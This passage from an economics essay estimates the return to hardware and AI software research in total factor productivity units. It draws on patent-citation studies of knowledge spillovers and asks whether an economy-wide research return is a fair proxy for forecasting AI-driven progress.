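To convert hardware's return into TFP units, we multiply it by the TFP gain from 1% better hardware, which gives 5 × 0.014 = 0.07. Dividing hardware's contribution to TFP growth by the growth of hardware research gives the same answer, 0.5/7 ≈ 0.07.

If hardware research doubles while all other research stays the same, a return of 0.07 implies that TFP will eventually be about 5% higher. Applying the aggregate return to the same doubling would give a rise of 27%. This is too high because the aggregate return also includes the effects of work outside hardware, such as plant breeding and warehouse reorganisation.

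The 0.07 may be too high, because a third is on the high side for hardware's share. On Byrne and colleagues' figures, chips contributed about 0.17 percentage points a year to TFP growth from 1974 to 2012. Dividing this by the 6.8% annual growth of chip research gives a return of about 0.025. Adding computer makers' contribution raises the return to about 0.045, although the research count then leaves out most research at computer companies.

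However, TFP excludes the use effect of cheaper computers. For IT as a whole, this effect was somewhat larger than the production effect from 2004 to 2012 (0.36 points against 0.28). If the same ratio held for hardware in the example, 1% more hardware research would raise output by about 0.16%. This is still less than half of 0.35, and general research also leads to extra investment.

The historical return to AI software research in TFP units is close to zero, because AI contributed so little to measured TFP before 2015. It will rise if AI becomes a larger part of the economy. With an own-unit return of 1, software research would match the aggregate return of 0.32 once a 1% gain in software efficiency raised TFP by 0.32%. Even if computing power were AI companies' only cost, their sales would have to equal about a third of GDP for this to happen. Hardware research is much closer to matching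 the aggregate. With an own-unit return of 5, it would do so once a 1% improvement in hardware raised TFP by 0.064%, about four and a half times as much as in the example.

### What a dollar of hardware research buys

One percent more hardware research costs much less than one percent more of all research, so to compare equal amounts of money, we divide hardware's return in TFP units by hardware's share of research spending. If that share is a tenth, spending equal to 1% of the whole research budget pays for 10% more hardware research, which raises TFP by about 0.71%. The same money spread over every field raises TFP by 0.35%.

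The two uses of the money are equally good if hardware's share is about 20%. In general, the break-even share is

hardware's share of TFP growth × (growth of all research ÷ growth of hardware research)

If the contribution to TFP growth is a third, this is 1/3 × 4.3/7, or 20%. If the contribution is 23%, which is what chips alone contributed from 1974 to 2012, it is 14%.

Hardware's share of research is hard to establish. Bloom and colleagues add up spending by chip firms worldwide, including Samsung and Toshiba, so we can't divide their total by US research spending. (The same mismatch affects the 0.07, which compares US productivity with worldwide chip research.) But we can check whether 20% is plausible. US research spending is roughly $1 trillion a year, so a fifth is $200 billion. Makers of computers and electronics produce about 1.5% of a GDP of around $30 trillion, or $450 billion.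 For hardware to reach 20%, their research spending would have to equal about 44% of the value they add to the economy.

That would be a lot even for a research-heavy industry, and some of its research is on medical and measuring instruments. Cloud companies that design their own chips belong to other industries, and counting their chip research would raise the hardware share. We guess that the share is nearer a tenth than a fifth. If so, a dollar of hardware research adds about twice as much to TFP as the average research dollar. If we use the 23% share of TFP growth for chips instead of a third, it adds about 1.4 times as much.

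Firms don't necessarily move their research budgets towards the fields with the highest returns to the economy, because much of the gain goes to their customers and to other firms that use their ideas.

### Knowledge that crosses between fields

Calculating either the own-unit return or the return in TFP units requires assuming that chip research improves only chips and that chips improve only through chip research. Both figures are too high when chip makers borrow ideas from other fields. The return in TFP units also leaves out gains in other industries that use ideas from chip makers, which biases it downward.

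If other fields' research was responsible for 0.1 of hardware's 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth, the return to hardware research falls from 0.07 to 0.06. If, in addition, hardware research was responsible for 0.3 of the 1.0 points of growth elsewhere, the return rises to 0.10.

The aggregate return includes all the knowledge that flows between American industries, so these flows don't bias it as a measure of what happens when all research grows together. But if only one field's research grows, that field gets no additional help from the others, which is another reason the aggregate return is too high for a single field.

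In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) use more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent offices to estimate which fields supply knowledge to which. They divide technology into 131 classes and calculate what share of each class's citations goes to each other class. From these shares they derive each class's "innovation centrality", which is high if many classes cite its patents, especially classes that are themselves central.

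Imagine an economy with only two fields. Chip patents make 80% of their citations to other chip patents, and patents in the other field make 5% of theirs to chips. Let c be the centrality of chips and 1 − c that of the other field. The centrality of a field is the sum of every field's centrality multiplied by the share of that field's citations it receives, so

c = 0.80 × c + 0.05 × (1 − c)

which gives c = 0.2. In Liu and Ma's model, 1% more research in a field raises long-run growth in proportion to the field's centrality. An extra dollar raises it in proportion to centrality divided by the field's share of research. If chips received a tenth of all research, a dollar spent on them would raise growth 2.25 times as much as a dollar spent on the other field (0.2/0.1 compared with 0.8/0.9).

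In the real data, medical science ranks first in centrality, computing second, and the class that contains semiconductors third. Liu and Ma calculate that the US spends too little of its research budget on the semiconductor class. This result, which does not rely on productivity data for chips, supports the conclusion that a dollar of hardware research adds more than average. They estimate that the best allocation of US research across all fields would benefit people as much as a 8% increase in consumption every year.

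Central fields also receive a large share of the citations from all other fields but cite peripheral fields very little. Chip research therefore probably supplies more knowledge to other fields than it draws from them, in which case 0.07 is more likely to be too low than too high. We can't correct this figure with industry sales data, because who learns from whom is only weakly related to who buys from whom (the correlation is about 0.3 in the US).

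Citations are an imperfect record of influence, since patenting in two fields may rise at the same time because demand for both has risen. Liu and Ma therefore use changes in tax rules that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. They find that patenting in a field rises after it rises in the fields it cites, but not after it rises in the fields that cite it. This is what we would expect if knowledge flows from cited fields to the fields that cite them.

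However, their main model can't provide a value of r because it assumes, like Romer's, that a permanent rise in research raises the growth rate forever. It is therefore more useful for ranking fields than for predicting how far a technology will advance.

*Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (Ngai and Samaniego, 2008) also uses patent citations, but finds that knowledge flows are weak between industries and strong between firms in the same industry. The two findings are compatible. In the two-field example, only 5% of the other field's citations go to chips, yet chips have a centrality of 20%, because each improvement in the other field helps later research there. These later gains take time, so over a few years only the weak direct links may matter.

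Weak links would also mean that the high return for chips comes mostly from the field itself. Ngai and Samaniego's equation for new knowledge has the same two exponents as the law of motion. In their 2008 draft, they conclude that productivity grows faster in some industries than in others mainly because some build on existing knowledge better, which corresponds to a lower β. In the published article, *Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (2011), they still attribute the differences mainly to how each industry produces knowledge, but find that the most important factor is how quickly returns diminish as an industry does more research at one time, which corresponds to λ.

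A chip industry with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 has the same r as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. But if AI multiplied research effort by 10, progress would initially speed up tenfold in the first industry and only about threefold in the second.

### When is the aggregate a fair proxy?

The aggregate return is a reasonable forecast of what AI researchers would add to TFP if they spread over all fields much as human researchers do now, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where machines do all the work in the economy. The aggregate return is a poor forecast if AI companies use their AI researchers mainly to improve chips and AI software.

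Even then, the figure can work for TFP if we apply it to total research. Suppose AI doubles hardware research and raises all other research by 10%, and hardware starts with a fifth of the research budget. Total research rises by 28%, and an aggregate return of 0.35 implies 9.0% more TFP. Separate returns for hardware (0.07) and general research (0.28) imply 7.9%. The results are close because, when hardware's share is a fifth, a dollar of hardware research raises TFP about as much as the average research dollar. If hardware's share were smaller, the aggregate method would understate the gain.

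The aggregate figure can also be defended as a cautious guess about future progress in chips and AI software. We know about Moore's law because chips improved so much, and a return estimated from a famous success may not last. Bloom and colleagues could study only fields with matching data on research and results. They considered the price of light, for example, but did not know how to count all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The aggregate avoids this selection because it includes failures as well as successes.

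The aggregate figure also includes the invention of new fields. If steam engines stop improving, electric motors can take over, and economy-wide TFP reflects the change. A return for one technology includes only progress within that technology. AI research may also exhaust its current methods and have to find new ones, so an average over many fields has some appeal for forecasts over several decades.

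To see whether their cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues looked at publicly traded US companies. For firms they could follow over three decades, they estimate β at 0.9 to 1.8, depending on whether they measure a firm's progress by sales, stock-market value, number of employees or sales per employee. These estimates imply an r between about 0.6 and 1.1, well above the aggregate return and well below the return for chips. These values of r are probably too high for the whole economy, because the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, and some firms grow by taking customers from others.

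The aggregate figure is an average over an unusual mix of activities. Its research spending includes money for books, music and films, as well as medical research, although longer lives don't directly raise the measured TFP of private business. Drug companies' research effort grew by 6.0% a year from 1970 to 2015, according to Bloom and colleagues. If research of this kind made up a fifth of the total, added nothing to measured TFP and grew at that rate, removing it would raise the aggregate return from 0.35 to about 0.39, but the adjusted figure still wouldn't measure how quickly AI algorithms improve.

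Industries also differ too much for one return to describe them all well. Ngai and Samaniego report in the 2008 draft that the correlation between research spending as a share of sales and TFP growth was only 0.33 across 133 US manufacturing industries. Including one outlier, an industry that makes biological products, lowers it to 0.15.

Direct estimates for chips and AI software are uncertain, but they at least measure the right technologies. Using the aggregate figure of 0.32 instead implies a sharp slowdown. At that return, if chip research kept growing by 6.8% a year, chip density would eventually grow by only 2.2% a year instead of 35%. If research effort on AI software kept growing as fast as OpenAI's did from 2022 to 2025, efficiency would eventually improve about 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold.

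Physical limits could cause such a slowdown in chips, because engineers can't make transistors smaller than atoms. But 0.32 would be too high for a field that had reached its limit, where the return to further research would be close to zero. A limit on density also wouldn't necessarily end progress in hardware quality. Bloom and colleagues note that chip makers have already begun to focus less on speed and more on saving energy.
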